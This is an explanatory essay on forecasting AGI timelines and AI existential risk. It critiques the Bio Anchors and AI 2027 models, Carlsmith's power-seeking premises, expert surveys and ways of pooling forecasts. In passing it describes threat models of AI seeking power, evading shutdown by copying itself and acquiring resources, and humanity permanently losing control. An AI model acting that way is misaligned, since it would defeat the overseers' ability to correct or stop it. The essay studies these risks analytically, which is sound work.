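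The 30% came mainly from a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra used a lower figure, expecting slower progress towards AGI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, as they could for a simple image test. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra should have raised the figure instead, because efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements.

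The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast by several years. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the physical computation used in training grows 3.6-fold a year, as it has recently. If algorithmic progress is 30% a year, reaching AGI takes 18 years from 2020, but if it is threefold a year, reaching AGI takes under 12.

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the figure. It would have been worth changing each input in turn to see which ones moved the forecast date most, and then spending the research time on those.

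Nobody has built AGI, so the reassessment can't show whether the five guesses about what AGI requires were any good. Its claim that the conclusion was twenty years too late is based on comparing an old forecast with newer ones. Still, Bio Anchors had an advantage over a bare date because readers could check and replace its inputs long before the outcome was known.

### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Its authors expected slower progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, others on the team had later dates, and readers should treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

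The group also published a model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times faster and more cheaply than a person. The simpler of its two versions works like this:

1. Start from the time horizon, a measure developed by the research group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a given success rate. At 80% success, the model set it at 15 minutes in 2025.
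2. Assume that the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months. Give about 40% of the weight to a curve on which later doublings take just as long, and about 40% to one on which each takes 10% less time than the one before.
3. Choose the horizon at which AI counts as a superhuman coder. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, chose ten years of work, and another chose a month and a half.
4. Add a few months for costs to fall, then shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

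The program repeated this many times with different random values for many of the inputs, which gave a distribution of dates.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long analysis by a computational physicist who writes under that name, objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, even if it starts at a nanosecond.

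The 10% was a judgement, but the original model used exactly 10% in every run. For other values, the table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each forecaster's threshold, before step 4. It assumes 167 working hours in a month.

| Each doubling takes | To 1.5 months of work | To ten years of work | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
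| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the 10% curve this changes the date by only eight months, so using that curve hides most of their disagreement.

titotal also ran the model backwards as a test. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. One of the model's own forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. This is a useful check for any forecasting model, because it needs no new data.

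The second version of the model, which the group preferred, begins with a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on a set of research tasks. The published description included a curve fitted to past scores on those tasks, but titotal found that the program instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves.

In the discussion of the critique, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model well. They also dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They defended using judgement where data were missing, and argued that acceleration is plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They still thought theirs was the best timelines model available. Lifland had already revised the model, and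 the revised version gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

The authors are right that every AGI model needs judgement, but Lifland also accepted that he had probably tuned some parameters towards his existing beliefs without intending to. A model built that way can still show what a belief implies, but its agreement with the belief is weak evidence that the belief is true.

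### Doubt that the spread leaves out

The AI 2027 model produced wide distributions, but they covered only the inputs the model varied. Changing the doubling time of an exponential curve can't turn it into a curve that levels off. To illustrate the uncertainty about the curve's shape, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend using the same METR data, without endorsing any of them.

| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches ten years of work |
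|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with speed-ups from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster doubling of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The average doubling time since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

Some of these curves leave out part of the data, which has to be justified, for example by claiming that the earliest AI models were too weak to count. But titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to all the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Eleven data points are too few to show which curve is right.

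As with reference classes, forecasters can account for this kind of doubt by running several types of curve and publishing each result with its weight. AI 2027 does this for its two main curves.

None of the curves helps if the time horizon is a poor guide to real work. In a November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real tasks are much messier than test tasks, and that AI's time horizon on them is shorter and growing more slowly than the forecasts implied.

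### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed a smaller boost from AI before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the new date for superintelligence as 2034. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

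In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

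Forecasters can share a model and still differ widely in how confident they are. All three here worked with the same model and had discussed the same evidence, but Kokotajlo's 80% range is about three years wide and Lifland's is about 43 years wide.

The August update also included a much simpler model that readers can check by hand. It assumes that the speed-up AI gives programmers, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the present speed-up were 1.2, the date would be about a year later, and if it were 4, about eight months earlier.

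Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that three ways of setting the requirement for the Automated Coder gave similar dates. But they fed all three into the same larger model, so the agreement couldn't reveal an error in the parts the three methods shared.

Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

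All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying the median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

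The authors used several simple extrapolations to get the new dates, which fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their model that matched the acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. This second method assumes that the model is sound and that the world is following a path to which it gave a low probability. But the model may be wrong, in which case the few matching runs may be a poor guide to what happens next. The authors looked for reasons why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusions.

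The evidence behind the revision is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Good forecasters should respond to new evidence, sometimes with large revisions, but medians that move by two or three years within months are a reason to distrust any range much narrower than that. The overall probability also depends on how likely the forecast's conditions are. If someone gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown, and a 25% chance to a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, the overall chance is 45%.

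### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed a way to include the chance that a whole argument is wrong. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of an event, the answer holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The underlying theory might be false, the model might not fit the problem, or someone might have made an arithmetical mistake. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

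P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety study puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the study is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. The study's figure accounts for only about 1% of this total, so refining it would barely change the total. A second safety argument would help far more. If it also had a 1% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance of both being wrong would be one in 10,000, and the total risk would drop to about two in a million.

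Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people had feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that the chance of the estimate being wrong is far greater than that. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify 10⁻⁴⁰ as an overall probability. This doesn't mean the collider was dangerous, since the risk could be tiny even if the physicist's argument failed.

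The same formula lowers high estimates, such as Amodei's 90% for a "country of geniuses" within ten years. If his reasoning has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the event would have a 30% chance in that case, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 78%.

The hardest number to choose is P(X|not A), the probability if the argument fails. A sensible choice is whatever the forecaster would have said without the argument, which usually means a base rate. The formula then becomes

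P(X) = base rate + P(A) × (model's estimate − base rate)

This has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction, with P(A) in place of r. In both cases the forecaster moves from the base rate towards the detailed estimate, but only as far as its reliability justifies.

For extinction from AI, the fallback estimate if a model is wrong could be 3.75%, the arithmetic mean from Freitas-Groff's catalogue of reference classes. If a model gives 0.01% and has a 10% chance of being wrong, the combined estimate is 0.38%, which is 38 times the model's figure. With the same chance of error, a model that gives 90% leads to a combined estimate of 81%. A very low estimate therefore needs an extremely reliable argument, and few arguments about AI are that reliable.

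A forecaster can also update P(A) when something happens that was unlikely under the model. Suppose that in August someone thought the AI Futures Project's model had a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and that if it was, the November acceleration had a 20% chance of happening. Under the model, the chance was at most 4%. After the acceleration, the probability that the model is badly wrong rises to at least 0.02/(0.02 + 0.036), or about 36%. It would rise less if METR's estimate turned out to be too high.

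### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Models of AI risk often break the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. The best-known example is Carlsmith's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

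| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
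| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

(An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, which need not mean extinction. The last premise can rise by only five points.)

Ten points is a small change for judgements as rough as these, yet the highest total is eight times the lowest. The same change affects the total more when the premise is unlikely. Raising a 40% premise to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising the 80% premise to 90% increases it by an eighth. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

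A reader can also update a single premise. Anyone who now gives 95% to the first one and keeps the rest gets 7.5%.

#### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky argues that this method tends to produce numbers that are too low. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. After Trump passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

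Silver probably didn't allow for what each success would reveal about the candidate. In an example with invented numbers, Trump has a 20% chance of being a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is 50%, as Silver said, but his chance of passing all six is 11%. If he passes the first four, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the markets' figure. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low starting probability might have been reasonable, and criticises only the 50% for the later stages.

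A second problem is that people avoid very high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-step argument more than 11%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read the research on overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake, because giving any one step 90% sounds reckless to them. Six steps at 90% give 53%, but lowering each to 70% as a precaution gives 12%. It is safer to multiply the uncorrected probabilities and then correct the result once.

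Multiplying the probabilities of the premises also leaves out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two for this.

Carlsmith also replies to the general objection. He argues that shortening the argument, or guessing the final probability directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong. Evidence that one method is biased doesn't show that another is better, and some events do require many steps. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics will work was one of Yudkowsky's examples, accepts in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method. The multiplication itself is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account.

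*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone can make an event look likely by listing many separate ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 26%, but at 10% each it is 65%. People who argue that AI could cause disaster in many ways rarely do this calculation, so the overestimate is harder to notice.

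A forecaster can test for both errors by estimating the same risk with a different number of steps. Carlsmith did this with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, as Carlsmith admits, because someone who has spent months on the six-premise version will find it hard to forget its answer. A stronger test would be to give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the longer one.

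## Weighing experts who disagree

Experts who share a model can still differ by decades about the late end of an AI timeline, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Estimates of risk vary far more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A forecaster has to decide how much such disagreement should reduce confidence in any one answer, though some of it disappears once everyone is answering the same question.

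### Two wordings, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). The survey asked both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

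Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to give dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have predicted when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

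The format of the question also affected answers within each wording. Half the respondents gave the year when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance by fixed dates. For high-level machine intelligence, the even-odds date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. In the raw answers, reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, but the median respondent asked about 20 years gave a 30% chance. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey weights them equally. Someone forecasting alone can answer in both formats and, if the answers conflict, work out which to change.

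The next survey had the same problem. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the even-odds dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both dates were earlier than in the previous survey, but they were still 56 years apart.

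Adamczewski found that reports of the 2023 survey mostly gave the earlier date, 2047. A reader who sees only that date can't know that the survey also worded the question another way and got a later one. Adamczewski's reanalysis combines the answers to both wordings and gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It also pools the answers by their median, where the original used the mean. Combining the wordings is reasonable if both describe the same event.

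The questions in surveys about AGI vary even more. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers said it already existed. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 under a stricter definition may agree with those researchers about everything AI can do today.

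IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so these figures are compatible with a tiny chance of extinction. Forecasters also make different assumptions about what people will do. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely because governments will probably restrict AI may agree with someone who thinks it is likely if governments don't.

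### Forecasting what a panel will say

Another complication is that some surveys ask respondents to predict what other experts will conclude. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel want forecasts they can score later, so for vague outcomes they ask what the panel itself will say when the time comes. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. They regularly question more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry.

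In 2025, the organisers of an expert panel misreported the answers to a question about AI progress. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the organisers reported as a 23% chance. Critics pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The organisers then reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

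For the spring 2026 AGI question, forecasters estimated the probability that the panel would agree that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, with median years of 2047 and 2050 respectively. AGI could arrive years before a majority accepts that it exists. If the panel never agrees too early, the forecasters' dates for AGI itself would be earlier than these, and their probability of AGI before 2100 would be at least 80%.

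### The disagreement that remains

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

The 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament tested what happens when people who disagree have time to talk. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

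At the end of the tournament, after months of discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. (IDM gives "near 3 per cent" as the tournament's result, which omits the superforecasters' estimate.) Each group had a plausible reason to discount the other. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks, while most superforecasters had never studied AI closely. On the questions that have resolved since, neither group was clearly more accurate.

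The organisers then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For eight weeks they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

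If the evidence both sides consider most relevant would barely narrow the gap between their forecasts, they are probably starting from very different priors. This fits the earlier finding that the choice of reference class can change an estimate a thousandfold. Their disagreement may also be mainly about how soon the harm would happen. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being.

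Forecasts of AI's impact have converged more. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters now also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. New evidence seems to have changed the superforecasters' views where discussion did not, though they can expect an enormous impact without expecting it to be harmful.

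Profession explains little of the disagreement within LEAP. When the organisers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, only 32 of 408 differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, a smaller study based on interviews with 25 researchers, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. The two results are compatible because only about a quarter of LEAP's industry group worked at the five leading AI companies.

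### Divided experts and unsure experts

A pooled forecast of 50% can mean that ten people are all undecided, or that five are certain the event will happen and five are certain it won't. The average doesn't show that at least five people in the second group are badly overconfident.

Researchers' forecasts for full automation of labour look like the second case. Adamczewski shows that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near one. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence don't split this way, but they still vary widely. When asked about the next 20 years, 15% of respondents gave a chance of 4% or lower and 15% gave 75% or higher. Researchers may not realise how divided they are, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

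Statisticians separate the two kinds of spread with a simple identity:

total variance = average variance within each forecaster's distribution + variance between forecasters' central estimates

The raw answers allow a rough calculation for high-level machine intelligence, using only the respondents who gave years.

1. The median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance were 5 and 50 years. On a logarithmic scale, and assuming a lognormal distribution, this gives a typical forecaster a standard deviation of ln(50/5)/2.56, or 0.90.
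2. The answers for a 50% chance ran from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. The standard deviation between forecasters is therefore ln(50/7)/2.07, or 0.95.
3. The total variance is 0.90² + 0.95², or 1.71, of which disagreement between forecasters makes up slightly more than half.
4. The total standard deviation is 1.31, so the pooled 80% range runs from about 4 to 107 years, compared with 5 to 50 for the typical forecaster.

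The pooled distribution is about 1.45 times as wide as the typical individual's, which is already within the range of corrections for overconfidence that the studies of economists and physicists suggested. Widening a pool that includes the experts' disagreement by the full factor of two would therefore be too much. LEAP's published dates seem to be medians of individual answers, which leave out the disagreement, so the factor of two makes more sense for them.

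### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose one expert gives a 12% chance of a catastrophe and another gives 0.25%. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 6.1%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.8%.

1. Convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). The odds are 0.136 and 0.0025.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root (or the nth root for n forecasters), which gives 0.0185.
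3. Convert back to a probability, 0.0185/1.0185, or 1.8%.

The median is the third common choice. With only two forecasts it equals the arithmetic mean, but the methods separate when more people join.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, 0.25% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 12%, 3%, 0.25% | 5.1% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 12%, 0.25%, 0.0001% | 4.1% | 0.25% | 0.07% |
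| 20%, 0.12% (the adversarial collaboration) | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

How to average the forecasts depends on why they differ, as with reference classes. If one of the forecasters understands the situation correctly and we can't tell which, the arithmetic mean is right. The high forecast should then have the most influence on the result, because a 50% chance that the risk is 12% already implies a risk of at least 6%.

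If forecasters understand the problem the same way and differ only through independent errors, the geometric mean of odds is better than the arithmetic mean. Changing one forecast from 0.25% to 0.0001% can lower the geometric mean substantially, but it barely changes the arithmetic mean. This sensitivity helps only if the person who says 0.0001% has good reasons for it. The geometric mean also fails if anyone answers zero, and so many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave answers close to 0% or 100% that Adamczewski couldn't use it without altering their answers. When forecasts below 10% were raised to 10% and those above 90% were lowered to 90%, the geometric mean gave about the same result as the arithmetic mean of the unaltered forecasts.

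Another convenience of the geometric mean is that experts can update on new evidence before or after pooling and get the same result. If the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, it multiplies the pooled odds by ten too. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean. Updating 12% and 0.25% separately on the same evidence gives 58% and 2.4%, which average 30%, but updating their average of 6.1% gives 39%. The difference goes away if we also give more weight to the expert who thought the evidence more likely. The laws of probability require this reweighting, but people who average forecasts usually skip it.

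Using the median limits the effect of absurd answers. Some respondents gave such distant dates for full automation of labour that the mean time until it had a 50% chance of happening was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. But the median doesn't reflect how worried a minority is, and it can jump when people prefer round numbers. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

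For AI risk, a mixture of methods seems best. Within a group that shares a general outlook, most differences are probably noise, so the median or the geometric mean works well. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration are more like two rival reference classes. A forecaster who can't say which group is right should take an arithmetic average of their medians, weighted by how likely each group is to be right. Equal weights give about 10%, and giving the sceptics 80% of the weight still gives about 4%.

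### Making the pool more extreme

If forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, their average is too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each moves to 80% after finding a separate piece of evidence. Each piece multiplied the odds by four. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds by 16 and reach 94%, but the average stays at 80%. Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which usually means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, 80% becomes 89%. If both people had found the same evidence, 80% would already be right.

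The adjustment has to move the pool away from the prior, which may not be 50%. If the prior is 1% and two people each reach 5% from separate evidence, each has multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so together they should reach 21%. Squaring the pooled odds would instead lower the forecast to 0.3%, because the usual formula treats anything below 50% as evidence against the event.

People disagree about whether the prior for extinction from AI is nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 6. Extremising a pooled estimate of 3%, which means moving it further from the prior, would raise it under the first prior and lower it under the second. It is safer to leave such a pool unadjusted.

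### Many respondents, few independent opinions

A survey of 1,580 people gives a precise estimate of what such people think, but their errors about AI may have common causes. They read many of the same papers and use the same AI systems. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

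If the errors of 1,580 respondents have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as informative as the average of 3.3 independent forecasters. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent is only about ten. Adding another thousand similar respondents would change almost nothing, but adding ten people from a field with different habits of thought might help. The real correlation is unknown because nobody can measure the errors in forecasts about AGI before it arrives.

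A survey's median forecast also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of people who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before it began, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of AI progress.

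Selection bias is less obvious in the researcher surveys. The 2024 survey had a response rate of about 10%, and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. If 20% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be 23%. Portfolio also reports that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. These two biases could push the estimates in opposite directions, and a larger sample would not correct either of them.

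### How far to defer

The case for deferring to the pool is strongest when people are equally able and have the same evidence. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. Suppose two equally careful clerks count the same pile of ballots and get 512 and 530. Neither has any reason to trust their own count more, even if each clearly remembers counting correctly. A forecaster who disagrees with peers about AI is in the same position, and keeping the original forecast means assuming that the others made the mistake.

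The disagreement also shows how accurate the peers are likely to be. On the logarithmic scale, researchers' even-odds dates for high-level machine intelligence had a standard deviation of 0.95, or a factor of about 2.6. If the respondents are equally well placed to know, each one's central estimate could easily be wrong by that much, before counting any errors they all share. In that case, none of them could justify an 80% range of five years around a date 20 years away.

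Critics of deference can reply that forecasters of AI are rarely peers in this sense. Each group knows something that the others don't.

| Group | Advantage | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | See unreleased systems | Chose the work, and often profit from high expectations |
| Academic AI researchers | Know the technology | Little experience of forecasting |
| AI safety researchers | Know the arguments about risk | Often entered the field because they were worried |
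| Superforecasters | Strong records on short-term questions | Less technical knowledge, and no record over decades |

The first advantage may be growing. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 17 expected the systems best at coding or AI research to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. If they are right, outsiders will forecast from older evidence.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts supports another reason for unequal weights, which is that some experts know the relevant arguments better than others. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend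 to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. An expert who has never encountered an argument can't have found a flaw in it, so that expert's low estimate is weaker evidence against it.

But this doesn't establish that the worried experts are right. People who find AI frightening have more reason to read about safety, so their concern may have caused their familiarity with it. People who study a subject because they believe in it can't dismiss everyone else as uninformed, since astrologers could then dismiss astronomers. The safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar with machine learning itself, and there were only about ten of them, mostly from one fellowship.

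If two experts' errors are independent, the most accurate average of their forecasts weights each expert by 1 divided by the square of their typical error. Suppose Ana gives a 90% chance of AGI by some date and Ben gives 10%. If they are equally reliable, averaging their log odds gives 50%. If Ben's typical error is twice Ana's, he gets a fifth of the weight and the result is 79%. Ana can therefore stay fairly confident, but only if she has grounds for thinking she is more reliable that don't depend on the forecast they disagree about. Ben not having used an AI system since 2023 would be a good reason to give him less weight, but his expecting AGI "too late" would not, because that assumes Ana's forecast is right.

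Very extreme forecasts require almost complete distrust of everyone else. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 risk estimates as 1%, 10% and 25%, and observes that outsiders have no consensus to follow, but the spread is still informative. A sceptic who gives the median researcher a 5% chance of being right can't put the risk below 0.5%. Someone who shared Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% but gave LeCun a 20% chance of being right would have to lower it to 79%.

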